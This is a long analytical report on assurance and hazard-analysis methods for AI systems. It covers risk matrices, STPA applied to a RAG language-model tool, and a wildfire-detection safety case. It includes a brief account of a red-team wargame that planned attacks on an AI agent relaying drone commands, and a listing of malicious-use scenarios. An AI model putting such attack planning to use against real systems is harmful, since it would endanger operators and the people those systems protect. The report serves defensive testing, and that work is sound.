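| What the stakeholder counts | Expected frequency of a death | Likelihood | Risk |
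|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year | One in about 2.6 years | Low | Low (3) |
| Deaths per use, where one use is a hurricane | One in about 5 uses | High | High (7) |
| Deaths per use, where one use is a building | One in about 51,000 uses | Very low | Low (3) |

If the agency would accept only a very low risk (1), the excess is 2 or 6 for the same system and the same deaths. Ward and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, warning that risk levels from the two likelihood scales are not directly comparable between stakeholders and that a person's tolerance may shift with the scale. The order of needs within one interview should be affected less, because the stakeholder rates them all on the same scale. But Ward and colleagues don't define a "use", and the table shows that the definition can matter as much as the choice of scale. An interviewer should at least write down what the stakeholder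 counted as a use.

Rating only the worst credible impact can also leave out a higher-ranked risk. Suppose one damaged building in 50 holds somebody whose injury gets significantly worse, though not life-threatening, because no crew arrives. That would happen about four times a year, which is a moderate likelihood. Combined with moderate severity, it makes a moderate risk (5), higher than the yearly rating for the deaths. Because the interviewer asks only about the worst outcome, the report would show the deaths as a low risk and omit the injuries.

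### No column for the workflow step

The Priority Report opens with the Use Case Description, which includes the workflow. The tables that follow list each need with its worst credible impact, its ratings and the stakeholder's tolerance, but they have no column for the workflow step at which the harm begins. A careful interviewer can record the step in the if-then statement or the notes, but it is possible to complete every table without connecting any risk to the workflow the stakeholder described in the first phase.

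In the hurricane system, the omission could lead the agency to improve the wrong step. "Accurate" sounds like a property of the classifier, so the agency might pay to improve that. Raising the share of damaged buildings the classifier flags from 95% to 97% would reduce the total number missed from about 98 to about 79. But nearly half of the misses occur at the next step, where adding a second reviewer could reduce the total to about 52. A table with a column for the step would need separate rows for the 50 buildings missed by the classifier and the 48 missed by the reviewer.

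Real systems of this kind have failed at other steps too. In 2024 a Florida response team flew drones after Hurricanes Debby and Helene, and a model from Texas A&M University assessed the damage to 415 buildings in 18 minutes of computing time. According to *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (2025), the map data did not line up with the drone photographs, which reduced the model's performance by at least 39.1%. People had to correct the alignment by hand, which delayed decisions. This fault belongs to step 2 of the hurricane form, where software crops an image for each building. Another limit arose at step 1, because agencies had chosen where to fly without the model in mind. According to *Challenges and Research Directions* (2025), only two of the team's Helene missions produced images the software could use.

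A sister model was used to detect blocked roads for the same hurricanes. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports that responders promptly inspected the damage it reported but largely ignored the roads it labelled clear, so they found false alarms much easier to tolerate than misses. This supports rating a missed building as severe, and it also identifies a human touchpoint where nobody is likely to catch the miss. A stakeholder could use the word "accurate" to cover all of these problems, although each needs a different remedy from a different person.

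### Are risk matrices any good?

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, pointed out that organisations had widely adopted risk matrices with little rigorous research into whether they improve decisions. He found that a typical matrix can compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards correctly and without ambiguity, and that it can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. NIST's matrix has this second fault because its top two rows are identical, so a catastrophe that happens 20 times a year gets the same rating as one that happens 200 times.

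Cox also argued that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when severe harms are rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a four-cell grid. Risk is frequency times severity, both range from 0 to 1, and the line between low and high is at 0.5. The example assumes that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is low on both, so the grid rates it a low risk, and its true risk is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is high on one, so the grid rates it medium, but its true risk is only 0.09. Under this assumption, every "medium" hazard has a lower true risk than every "low" one.

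The condition is common because people work hardest to prevent the worst harms, which makes them rarer. It holds in the hurricane example, where the worsened injuries are ten times as frequent as the deaths. Anyone who considers a death more than ten times as bad as one of those injuries should regard the deaths as the greater risk, but NIST's matrix rates the deaths low and the injuries moderate.

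Vatanpour and colleagues examined how often this happens with real data, using twelve infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The severity and frequency of these infections were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). The matrix ranked the observed infections correctly, although its "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. The researchers had to add invented data points that followed the same trend to produce the reversal Cox had warned of. They concluded that the flaw is real but had limited practical effect in this case, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

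Opinion has remained divided since then. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) supports Cox's view and describes its growing acceptance among scientists, engineers and managers. Talbot (2018), a practitioner, accepts that matrices have many limitations but finds them effective for getting timely results in facilitated workshops.

PRIORITIZE is close to the kind of workshop Talbot has in mind. The interviewer asks for the reason behind each rating, and the stakeholder can overrule the initial order, so the matrix need not determine the result. The comparison with tolerance is harder to defend. Ranking six needs requires only that their ratings be in roughly the right order, but a finding of "above acceptable level" depends on each rating being correct. In the hurricane example, the rating moved by four levels when the stakeholder counted differently. Subtracting one level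 from another also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and nothing in the scales supports that assumption.

### A robot that takes vital signs

The interview begins a longer process in which MITRE discovers assurance needs, characterizes and prioritizes the risks, evaluates them and manages them. Evaluation can include tests of the algorithm, of the whole system and of people using it. To manage a risk, a team might redesign the system, restrict its use or train its operators. The team then assesses the risk that remains. During this process, the team also writes an assurance plan that stays with the system and records who must monitor it and which changes would require a new assessment.

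Robbins and colleagues tried the process in five quick pilots of a tool for searching policies, a program that recommends courses of action, a microscope, a biometric system and a hospital robot. Slides from MITRE (2024) give some results. The microscope uses AI to help pathologists diagnose cancer and displays its findings over the view of the sample. When MITRE's team used software to imitate poor focus, bad lighting and lens faults, the system had trouble identifying potentially cancerous cells. The team advised the manufacturer to refine it before clinical use. In a review of systems that check identity documents, MITRE found that forged data could fool them. For uses where security mattered most, it suggested looking documents up in an online database. It also found a risk that staff would rely on the systems too much or hardly use them.

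Robbins and colleagues describe the robot in the most detail. MITRE bought a general-purpose robot and wrote the software for it. A clinician or a schedule assigns it a patient. The robot then finds the room, verifies who the patient is, moves into position, measures vital signs with a camera, enters them in the medical record and returns to where it started.

On the first pass, the team identified two especially serious hazards. The robot could mistake one patient for another, which could put readings in the wrong record and lead to the wrong treatment. It could also get lost, which would usually do less harm, by delaying care or wasting time, but the team expected this to happen often. Tests supported both judgements, and the team changed the design. To confirm identity, the robot now used several checks that hospitals already use, such as the patient's wristband, name and date of birth.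 For navigation, the team added a separate positioning system, similar to an indoor GPS, to check the robot's own estimate of its location.

The identity checks are meant to ensure that the robot measures the wrong patient only if several unlikely, independent failures coincide. If each of three checks misses a wrong patient once in 100 times, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million times. But a confused patient may agree to any name and any date of birth. If such patients cause half of the name check's failures, the name and date checks fail together at least once in 200 times, and all three fail together about once in 20,000 times, which is 50 times as often as if the checks were independent. A list of the robot's steps doesn't show this shared cause, so an engineer can find it only by asking what the checks have in common.

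When the team repeated the process on the finished robot, it found 58 risks. Some came from the redesign, because the new components could fail in new ways. The team tested the robot offline, in simulation, on the hardware and with human participants, and judged the risks adequately controlled, though some parts could still be improved. The team wrote plans for later monitoring and maintenance but did not carry them out.

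This is the best evidence so far that breaking a system into steps can help people find its risks, but it is weak. Although both leading hazards belong to a particular step and the team fixed each one there, the team might well have named both without listing the steps. Everybody who works in a hospital knows about mistaken identity, which is why hospitals check wristbands, and anyone who has watched a mobile robot would expect it to get lost now and then. The second pass is more persuasive evidence that a redesign makes an earlier description of the system out of date.

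Two lessons that Robbins and colleagues draw from the pilots are relevant to the missing column. First, one assurance problem can cause several harms and one harm can have several causes, each with its own severity and likelihood. A table that allows one worst impact per need can't record that. Second, some problems in one pilot began before the system ran, because its designers had done too little to capture expert knowledge of the subject. This made the outputs less valid, but the fault didn't belong under any workflow step. The team also found that the report from the discovery step was useful even when the investigation went no further, and that agreeing on terms was essential because developers, investigators and stakeholders used different ones.

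### What the inventors' own trials can show

The pilots show that MITRE's staff can apply the process to quite different systems, that it yields specific findings, and that a team will sometimes change a design because of them. They don't show whether anyone else could do the same, how many risks the process missed, or whether an experienced safety engineer would have found as many risks without it. MITRE had also written the robot software it was assessing, so its staff already knew that system far better than an outside interviewer would.

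*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for assessors who have no part in the system. It divides a project by the stages of its development and the people responsible for each. The stages run from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring the finished system. The assessor interviews leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and members of affected communities, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then uses a grid of good practice to grade each stage at one of four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how the team worked and for the results.

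The researchers tried the protocol on two systems. The first tagged business documents for a large private firm, which had already retired it. They interviewed four employees about that system. The second, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people about it, including three end users. At the firm, the development team had consulted the intended users too little at the start and ended up, in one designer's words, "building something that no one was asking for". At the agency, an end user wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way of finding out.

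Interviewing people in several roles makes it easier to catch mistakes that MITRE's interviewer would repeat back to the stakeholder. A project leader at the firm might have summarized the mission problem well without knowing that the users didn't have it. In the hurricane system, an assessor who interviewed the reviewer would have a good chance of learning that she never sees the unflagged buildings. But Kim and colleagues arrange their findings by stage of development, so their method has no set place for the workflow step either.

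Wider interviewing has drawbacks. An end user at the housing agency found the questions so remote from everyday work that they doubted their answers had helped. They also thought that people in need of housing might not understand the questions at all. Staff had left both projects and taken knowledge with them. The researchers also consulted six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, who on the whole found the method sound and easy to learn, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to an outside assessment.

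Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory, and it has some of the same limits as MITRE's. They ran both trials themselves and collected no data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the interview-based half of the method much more thoroughly than the half based on outcomes. They also designed their grid using interviews about the first system, then used it to grade that system. The six experts judged the method after a ten-minute presentation.

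They propose a stronger test for future work, in which some teams would use the method, others would keep their existing practices, and researchers would follow the systems over time. MITRE's protocol could go through a similar trial at little expense. All the interviewers would examine the same system, half using the present report form and half using a form with a column for the workflow step. Later testing would show which group had more often directed testers to the right part of the system.

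## A language model for intelligence analysts: hazard analysis along the workflow

Intelligence analysts read many long reports to write a few short ones, and a language model could do some of the reading. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) examine a fictional system that does this in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*. They did the work for MITRE to support the Defense Department's office for developmental testing, which wants better ways to test generative AI. They cite MITRE's interview protocol as a source, but they first examine how an error could pass from a question to a decision, and consult stakeholders afterwards.

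The system uses *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Software cuts documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When an analyst types a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. A large language model then writes an answer based on them. This lets the model use documents that were not in its training data and the analyst see where an answer came from. Errors can occur when the search misses the right passage or when the model strays from the passages it receives.

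Charnetzki and Pomales use a business analogy. A business development specialist picks a set of sources and asks the system about industry trends and competitors' activities. She uses the answers to advise her supervisor on how to respond and to answer senior leaders' questions quickly.

### Stars on a flow chart

An *activity diagram* is a flow chart that shows the order in which people and machines do the tasks in a workflow. Charnetzki and Pomales draw one for the analysts' work and star every activity that uses the language model, so that testers can isolate those steps. Unlike the numbered list on MITRE's interview form, an activity diagram can show branches and loops. Pomales and colleagues, who had recommended such diagrams a year earlier, warned that drawing a system does not replace rigorous tests of how it behaves.

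The stars draw attention to the AI, but a hazard may begin at an unstarred step. If the specialist leaves the trade press out of her sources, the answer will be incomplete even if every starred step works perfectly.

### Hazard analysis in four steps

To find the hazards, Charnetzki and Pomales use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that engineers need it because older methods are often unsuited to software. In those methods, engineers break a machine into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the estimates. This works if the components behave the same way alone as they do together and no feedback loops connect them, but software often breaks both conditions. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, sensors in them falsely signalled contact with the ground. The software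 treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres up. No component had failed, since the sensors were expected to produce such noise and the software met its requirements, which didn't mention it.

STPA therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers ask who or what can give which commands, what information each command is based on, and when a command would be dangerous. Charnetzki and Pomales present the results of their analysis but do not work through any individual command, so the example here is invented.

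A director at a chip maker asks whether a rival will open a second factory this year. The firm's collection contains a January report saying that the rival has postponed the factory and a March report saying that builders have started work. The March report names only the rival's subsidiary, so the search misses it. The language model writes that the rival has postponed the factory and cites the January report. The analyst opens the report, sees that it supports the answer, and adds the answer to the director's briefing.

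The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. A *loss* involves anything stakeholders value, such as a life, a mission or, here, market share (L-1). A *hazard* in STPA is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions. For the chip maker it might be "the briefing contradicts the newest evidence the firm holds" (H-1). "The model makes things up" would be a poor choice because it describes a part and a cause. Engineers who started from it would miss this case, in which the model made nothing up. They then restate the hazard as a *constraint* that the briefing must agree with the newest evidence. In case that constraint fails, they can add a second one that somebody must find and correct the error before the director acts on it.

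In the second step, engineers draw the *control structure*, a map of commands and feedback. The chip maker's looks like this:

| Controller | Command | What it controls | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | Sets questions and deadlines | Analyst | The finished briefing |
| Analyst | Chooses sources and types queries | Language-model system | Answers and cited passages |
| Analyst | Adds, corrects or removes answers | Briefing | The briefing's current text |

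Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing this map sometimes exposes a flaw, such as a controller who lacks the feedback to choose a safe command. The analyst is in that position because she has to keep the briefing consistent with all the firm's evidence but sees only the passages that the search found.

The third step is to look for *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that would lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four ways for a command to be unsafe. Here they are for the analyst's command "add an answer":

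| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it | The analyst leaves out a correct answer when the director must decide today |
| The controller gives it | The analyst adds an answer when a newer document in the collection contradicts it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The analyst adds the answer after the director has decided |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The analyst leaves the answer in place after a new report overturns it |

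The last row applies only to commands with a duration, which this one would have if the briefing were a live web page. The first and third rows don't lead to H-1, because a missing answer contradicts nothing. Leveson and Thomas treat such a mismatch as a sign that the list of hazards is incomplete, so the engineers would add H-2, "the briefing lacks an answer the director needs".

The second row describes what happened at the chip maker. A full statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the actor (the analyst), the type (gives the command), the command (add an answer), the context (when a newer document in the collection contradicts the answer) and the hazard (H-1). The context must be a fact about the world. "When she wrongly believes the answer is right" is a reason for the action, so it belongs in the next step, which covers reasons.

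Finally, engineers write *loss scenarios* that explain why the unsafe action might occur. In one, the analyst wrongly believes that the collection holds nothing newer, because the screen lists only the documents the system used. Her checking procedure doesn't reveal the mistake, since opening the cited report only confirms the answer. If she is short of time or automation bias has set in, she may not check at all. In a second kind of scenario, the controller acts safely and the harm happens anyway. For example, the analyst might hold the answer back, but the director's deputy puts the same question to the system and gets the same reply.

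Each scenario suggests a remedy or a test. The system could list recent documents that nearly matched the query, or repeat the search with the names of subsidiaries. Testers could plant contradictory reports in a trial collection and count how many the analysts notice. Asking whether the language model was accurate, or whether a human reviewed its output, would not have led to any of these measures.

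Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but there is no such list of the contexts in which a command is unsafe. An engineer who never thought of subsidiaries could fill in every cell of the table and still miss the scenario that matters.

### Six scenarios on one chain

Starting such an analysis from scratch is slow even for experts, and the long lists of hazards it produces can overwhelm the managers who must choose among them. Charnetzki and Pomales therefore analysed RAG systems in general, drawing on published accounts of generative AI's risks, and condensed the result into a reference model that other teams can adapt. In the model, a user enters a query, the system generates an output, the user acts or makes a decision, and harm may follow. They place six "critical hazard scenarios" along this sequence, which they regard as the most common worst cases,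 and rate each one for the fictional system.

| Scenario | Place on the chain | Technical risk | Mission impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious user succeeds in generating malicious content | Query | High | Moderate |
| A user puts the system to an unauthorised use | Query | Low | Moderate |
| The system produces unacceptable content from a harmless prompt | Output | Low | Low |
| Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected | Between output and action | High | High |
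| The user can't correct output of unacceptable quality | Between output and action | Low | High |
| The user relies on the system too much or too little | Action | Moderate | Moderate |

An answer has unacceptable content if it leaks sensitive information, even if it is true, and unacceptable quality if it is wrong, incomplete or overconfident. The chain also shows where designers can put safeguards. Access controls, input checks and user training belong at the query. After the output, users need source references, explanations and other ways to detect a bad answer, and a way to override it or fall back on another method.

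This model adds a column for the workflow step where a harm begins, which MITRE's interview report lacked. A team that rates "undetected poor output" as its worst risk already knows to look at what happens between the answer and the decision.

But the reference model is also a simplification. As drawn, it is a chain of events separated by guardrails, and Leveson and Thomas criticise older methods for describing accidents in a similar way, as chains of events with barriers between them. A chain cannot show loops. Suppose the chip maker files its briefings in the same collection that the system searches. A month later another analyst asks about the factory, and the search returns both the January report and the briefing based on it. The answer now appears to have two sources when it has only one. To find this hazard, an engineer would need the full control structure, with an arrow from the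 briefing back to the documents.

### Why undetected errors came first

AI specialists use the activity diagram and the reference model to judge how prevalent each hazard is likely to be in the system, which gives the technical risk. Users and mission experts then judge how badly the hazard would damage the mission. In MITRE's interview, the stakeholder instead supplies both the severity and the likelihood, though few stakeholders know both AI and the mission well.

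Charnetzki and Pomales publish no reasons for their ratings, but the likely reasons follow from the questions they would ask each team. For undetected poor output, they would ask whether queries involve complex reasoning or synthesis, whether the documents contradict each other or public information, whether the system must infer answers that the documents don't state directly, and how users will judge quality. The fictional system does badly on most of these. Finding a trend in competitors' behaviour means combining many sources, which often disagree, and probably no single document states the trend. The specialist also asks because she doesn't know the answer, so she may not recognise a wrong one. The mission impact is high because the answers go to senior leaders who want to respond quickly.

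Each of the other scenarios has at least one lower rating. Being unable to correct a bad answer would be just as damaging, but an analyst who has spotted the error can usually discard the answer and read the documents herself. Malicious use has a high technical risk but only a moderate effect on the mission. Harmless prompts rarely produce unacceptable content when the subject is market trends, and such content would do little damage here.

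The two ratings are never combined into a score. Undetected poor output still ranks first under any sensible weighting, because no other scenario exceeds it on either rating. The order of the other scenarios depends on how the ratings are combined. If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, adding the ratings ties uncorrectable output with misplaced reliance at 4, while multiplying them puts misplaced reliance ahead by 4 to 3.

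The scenarios also overlap. Relying too much on the system has moderate ratings, but it is one of the main reasons that poor output goes undetected, which has high ratings. A test manager who funded work on only the top scenario would still have to study overreliance.

### Four levels of testing

Charnetzki and Pomales match each scenario to tests at up to four levels. They wanted to give testers several options because contractors and model developers often limit what testers can see. At the outermost level, a tester needs the working system and some users. Each level further in requires more access to the system's internals.

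| Level | What testers examine | What they measure or do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | People using the tool, with its guardrails | Whether users catch and correct errors, how far they trust it, whether guardrails hold | The working system and representative users |
| Capability | The whole tool, from question to answer | Answer correctness and relevance, resistance to misuse | Permission to enter queries and read the answers |
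| Component | Retrieval and generation separately | Context precision, recall and relevance, and faithfulness | The passages retrieved for each query |
| Model | The language model or embedding model alone | Benchmark scores, developers' documentation | The model itself, or its published documentation |

Among the component measures, context precision is the share of retrieved passages that are useful, and context recall is the share of the necessary information that the search found. Context relevance is how closely the retrieved text relates to the question. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Testers measure answer correctness by comparing the output with reference answers, which experts have to write in advance.

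In the factory example, the search returned one of two relevant reports, and the model summarised it accurately. Context precision and faithfulness are both 100%, but context recall is 50%, and the answer is relevant but wrong. A supplier could truthfully claim a perfect score by reporting only faithfulness. If testers measured only correctness, they would find the error but not know whether to repair the search or replace the model. The low context recall shows that the fault is in the search, which is the practical reason for splitting the tool into components.

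None of these figures shows whether the analyst would have noticed. The number of wrong answers that reach the briefing is

wrong answers in the briefing = n × (1 − a) × (1 − d)

where n is the number of questions, a is the share that the tool answers correctly, and d is the share of wrong answers that the analysts catch. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions the tool gets 90% right and the analysts catch 60% of the errors. Forty wrong answers get through. A better model then raises the tool's score to 95%, the analysts come to trust it, and they catch only 20% of the errors. Forty still get through. Tests at the capability level would show a clear improvement, and only a trial with real users would show that the briefing was no more reliable.

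Of the six scenarios, only undetected poor output has tests at all four levels. Two others, uncorrectable output and misplaced reliance, have tests only at the system level, so model benchmarks can't assess them, however much access the tester has to the model. Testing them requires trials with people, which are slow and expensive, so a programme short of time may well skip those trials.

### Earlier and later uses of the method

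Charnetzki and Pomales built on work at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) analysed a system that would answer questions about military planning orders, which can exceed 100 pages each. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is that the system returns a wrong answer. He listed 17 unsafe control actions and marked which published measures of language models were relevant to each.

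Some kinds of measure had no bearing on the losses, and the research literature had no useful measures for certain security risks, such as the system giving access to unauthorised people. A team that started with the available benchmarks would have run some irrelevant tests and missed those security risks.

Only one of Schulker's 17 actions, "Human does not provide oversight of system outputs", belongs to a person. Eleven concern the embedding model, the search or the language model. Charnetzki and Pomales, working on a very similar system, include the user in five of their six scenarios and separately describe how a user might fail to notice an error, be unable to correct it, or trust the tool too much. Both analyses follow STPA, but they differ in what the analysts chose to examine closely, which would lead to quite different test plans.

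The institute has since used the method's security variant, STPA-Sec, created by William Young, a former US Air Force commander. It has the same steps, but in the last one engineers also ask how an attacker could cause each unsafe action. Accidents and attacks often stem from the same design flaw, so one remedy may prevent both. At the chip maker, the flaw that hid the March report would also help an attacker who wanted the director to see only a misleading report.

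Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, tested STPA-Sec in a wargame. In the scenario, one operator supervises a swarm of drones guarding a base, and an AI agent relays instructions and alerts. A blue team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. A red team, with incomplete knowledge of the system, used a modified version to plan attacks. Both teams identified the same four losses, but blue listed loss of life first and red listed loss of sensitive information first. They also identified most of the same hazards, though blue left out the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable.

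Red came up with 21 potential attacks, 20 of them relevant to the system. Blue had not anticipated 11, and 10 were at least partly successful. Some were aimed at the sensors or the operator's attention and didn't involve tampering with an AI model. Walsh and colleagues see this breadth as a benefit, because earlier research at the institute had found that people who test generative AI systems by attacking them tend to concentrate on the model and neglect real-world harm.

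The game is more useful as a warning that an STPA analysis can miss things. People who knew STPA well applied it to a system they had designed, and about half of the opposing team's ideas still surprised them. The result doesn't show how much STPA helped, because no team defended the same system without it. The game also left at least one attack unresolved, with the verdict that only a practical test could settle it.

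### What it adds, and what it takes

Interviews reveal the hazards that stakeholders already fear, but STPA is better suited to finding hazards that nobody is responsible for because they arise between parts of the system. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) makes this case for AI, arguing that people who examine the training data or the model in isolation overlook hazards that come from how components interact or how a company develops them.

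*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) describes an example from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes. The corporation's managers write weekly reports about their customers. Two language-processing models search these reports for bad news that could affect several customers at once, and people review what the models flag. The first hazard the paper lists is that managers don't record bad news. Even a perfect model could not find news that is missing from the reports, so testing the models would not reveal this problem. The remedy is better guidance for managers.

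That analysis also took a lot of work. For this fairly modest tool, Crombie and Byrne drew 13 control structures, wrote 155 loss scenarios and proposed more than 100 mitigations. MITRE's interview, by comparison, takes about six hours.

Accounts of how much work STPA takes differ sharply. Leveson and Thomas report that it has found everything that older methods found, and more, in less time. They helped create the method, and they compare it with other engineering analyses, which are also laborious. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) calls it labour-intensive, dependent on experts and hard to fit into ordinary software development. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, rather than value, as the main limit on the method's use.

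Skill matters at least as much as time. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government project that had spent several years applying STPA to an important information system without the results its sponsors expected. The auditors scored 70 items against an industry standard. Fifty-seven scored zero because the team had not addressed them, and none received full marks. The engineers were talented and used the right vocabulary, but they had no formal training in the method, no experienced facilitator and no plan for carrying it out. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the standard came out only in March 2025. Thomas co-developed STPA and Young created STPA-Sec, so they also have an interest in blaming the execution rather than the method. Still, STPA is easy to misuse if a capable team can believe for years that it is following the method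 while skipping most of the steps. Thomas and Young contrast the project with a US Air Force team that spent one or two weeks on STPA, including training, before the flight test of an aircraft flown by AI.

Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reaches a similar view from the US Army's perspective. An analysis of a planned family of aircraft revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that cut across several disciplines. Its success depended heavily on who took part. Mutuel considers STPA a way forward for AI but "not a complete solution".

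Language models can do some of the work of hazard analysis. Hong and colleagues used one to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. In a few minutes, and for less than two dollars, it helped them derive 1,159 hazards from 145 losses. They merged these hazards into 50, but Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten, because a long list is hard to review and makes gaps harder to see. Somebody still has to decide which hazards matter. The assistant also needs checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards, including a report being emailed with known errors unresolved.

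A reference model with six scenarios is a reasonable compromise between a six-hour interview and 155 loss scenarios. An inexperienced team can start with the six and apply the full method only to the one or two that rate highest. If the team skips the full method, it will miss hazards specific to its own system, such as the missing subsidiary.

### When nobody asks a question

In the reference model, a person types a query and a person decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent may run without either step. Suppose the chip maker replaces its question-answering tool with an agent that reads new documents every night and updates the director's briefing itself. This removes the step where the analyst could catch a bad answer before it had any effect. "Output of unacceptable quality goes undetected" still fairly describes the danger, but source references and explanations now protect people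 only if someone reads them the next morning.

STPA itself works better, because a controller can be a person or a machine. The agent takes the analyst's place in the control structure, and the wording of the unsafe action barely changes to "the agent adds an answer when a newer document contradicts it." In the drone wargame, Walsh and colleagues had no difficulty drawing an agent between the operator and the aircraft. The harder problem is that the order of an agent's steps can change, so engineers can't list every context in advance.

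Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose turning the hazards into rules that software can enforce. Engineers use STPA to find dangerous data flows and sequences of tool calls, then write specifications that rule them out. At the chip maker, one rule might bar the agent from changing an answer in the briefing until it has run a second search for newer documents. Another might stop it from sending anything outside the firm after it has opened a confidential file. Such rules would apply even when nobody is watching, and Doshi and colleagues hope they will reduce how often users must be asked for confirmation. But the rules can guarantee only what somebody thought to specify. A rule that requires a second search is satisfied even if that search also fails to connect the subsidiary with the rival.

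## Arguing from the parts to the whole: a wildfire satellite and the Pentagon's framework

An interview or a hazard analysis gives engineers a list of things that could go wrong. Before anyone relies on the system, somebody has to argue that it is good enough despite that list. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system is true. If the claim is that the system is safe, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. They split the main claim into smaller and smaller ones until each can be supported directly by evidence such as a test result. They often draw the argument as a tree, which also records the assumptions behind each claim and the conditions in which it holds.

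*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety assurance case for a neural network that detects wildfires from orbit. The paper describes it as the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learned component, and reports the failures as well as the successes.

### From a missed fire to six pixels

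NASA runs a fire-alert service called FIRMS. Its satellites revisit a place every 14 hours to two days, and reports take about three hours, so in the worst case a fire burns for about 51 hours before anyone receives an alert. The planned system would shorten the wait with eight small satellites, each carrying the network. A satellite can send down only about 30 full images in an eight-minute pass over its ground station, but it can send 30 short text alerts in 0.12 seconds. The network therefore checks the images for fires on board, and the satellite transmits only a location and a time. The fire service decides how to respond.

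The method, AMLAS, also comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS starts from safety requirements for the whole system, which engineers must already have derived from its hazards. The wildfire system had two hazards and four requirements, and Hawkins and colleagues turned three of the four into requirements on the network.

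| Hazard | Requirement on the whole system | Requirement on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Fire services miss an emergency | Locate a fire to within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 metres) or more outside the real fire |
| Fire services miss an emergency | Tell them within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Fire services miss an emergency | Identify 95% of the active fires the instrument captures | Find 95% of fires that meet a standard threshold for satellite images |
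| Fire services go to a false emergency | Raise no more false alerts than FIRMS, which averages 52 a month | Raise no more than 52 false alerts a month |

The three-hour limit has no counterpart in the last column because the delay depends mostly on how often a satellite passes and how long communication takes.

The 95% and the 52 come from FIRMS's performance, on the reasoning that a new service should be at least as good as the old one. FIRMS misses 5% of fires, and about 52 of its roughly 5,000 detections in an average month are false. But those monthly figures cover the whole United States, while the planned deployment covers Oregon, which has less than 3% of the country's area. The limit would therefore allow the satellites to raise as many false alerts in Oregon alone as FIRMS raises nationwide.

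### Arguing for the data, the training and the tests

The network also has to perform this well across 1,800 combinations of conditions: five types of land, three sizes of fire, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons. Hawkins and colleagues wanted their data to include every combination, but their main internal test set had only 1,000 images.

They argue that the requirements for the data are good enough and that the data meet them. The developers trained the network on images of South America that the Landsat-8 satellite took in 2018. A program had labelled the fires, and nobody had corrected its labels by hand. Hawkins and colleagues note that the program could mistake intense heat in cities for fire. One of their requirements was that every image containing a fire must have a correct label. When they compared labels with photographs, they found a small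 error rate, which they accepted as normal for a large data set.

The argument about training rests partly on a log in which the developers justified their choices. Their first version missed large areas of fire, so they cut the images into smaller tiles, 48 pixels on a side, to give the network practice with fires that run off the edge of a picture. To score the result, they compared the area the network marked as fire with the area in the label:

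overlap score = area marked in both ÷ area marked in either

They calculated the same score for the area that wasn't burning, and the two together averaged 0.93. They chose cut-offs after studying the scores. A tile counted as a miss if its score for fire was below 0.3, and as a false alarm if its score for the non-burning area was below 0.99. By these cut-offs, the 1,000 test tiles produced eight misses and no false alarms.

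Both results are weaker than they look. Each tile has 2,304 pixels, so the network could wrongly mark 23 pixels as burning in a tile with no fire, an area of about two hectares, and still score above 0.99. The claim that the network finds 99.2% of fires counts the eight misses against all the tiles, whether or not they contained a fire. If fewer than 160 tiles contained one, the network missed more than the permitted 5%.

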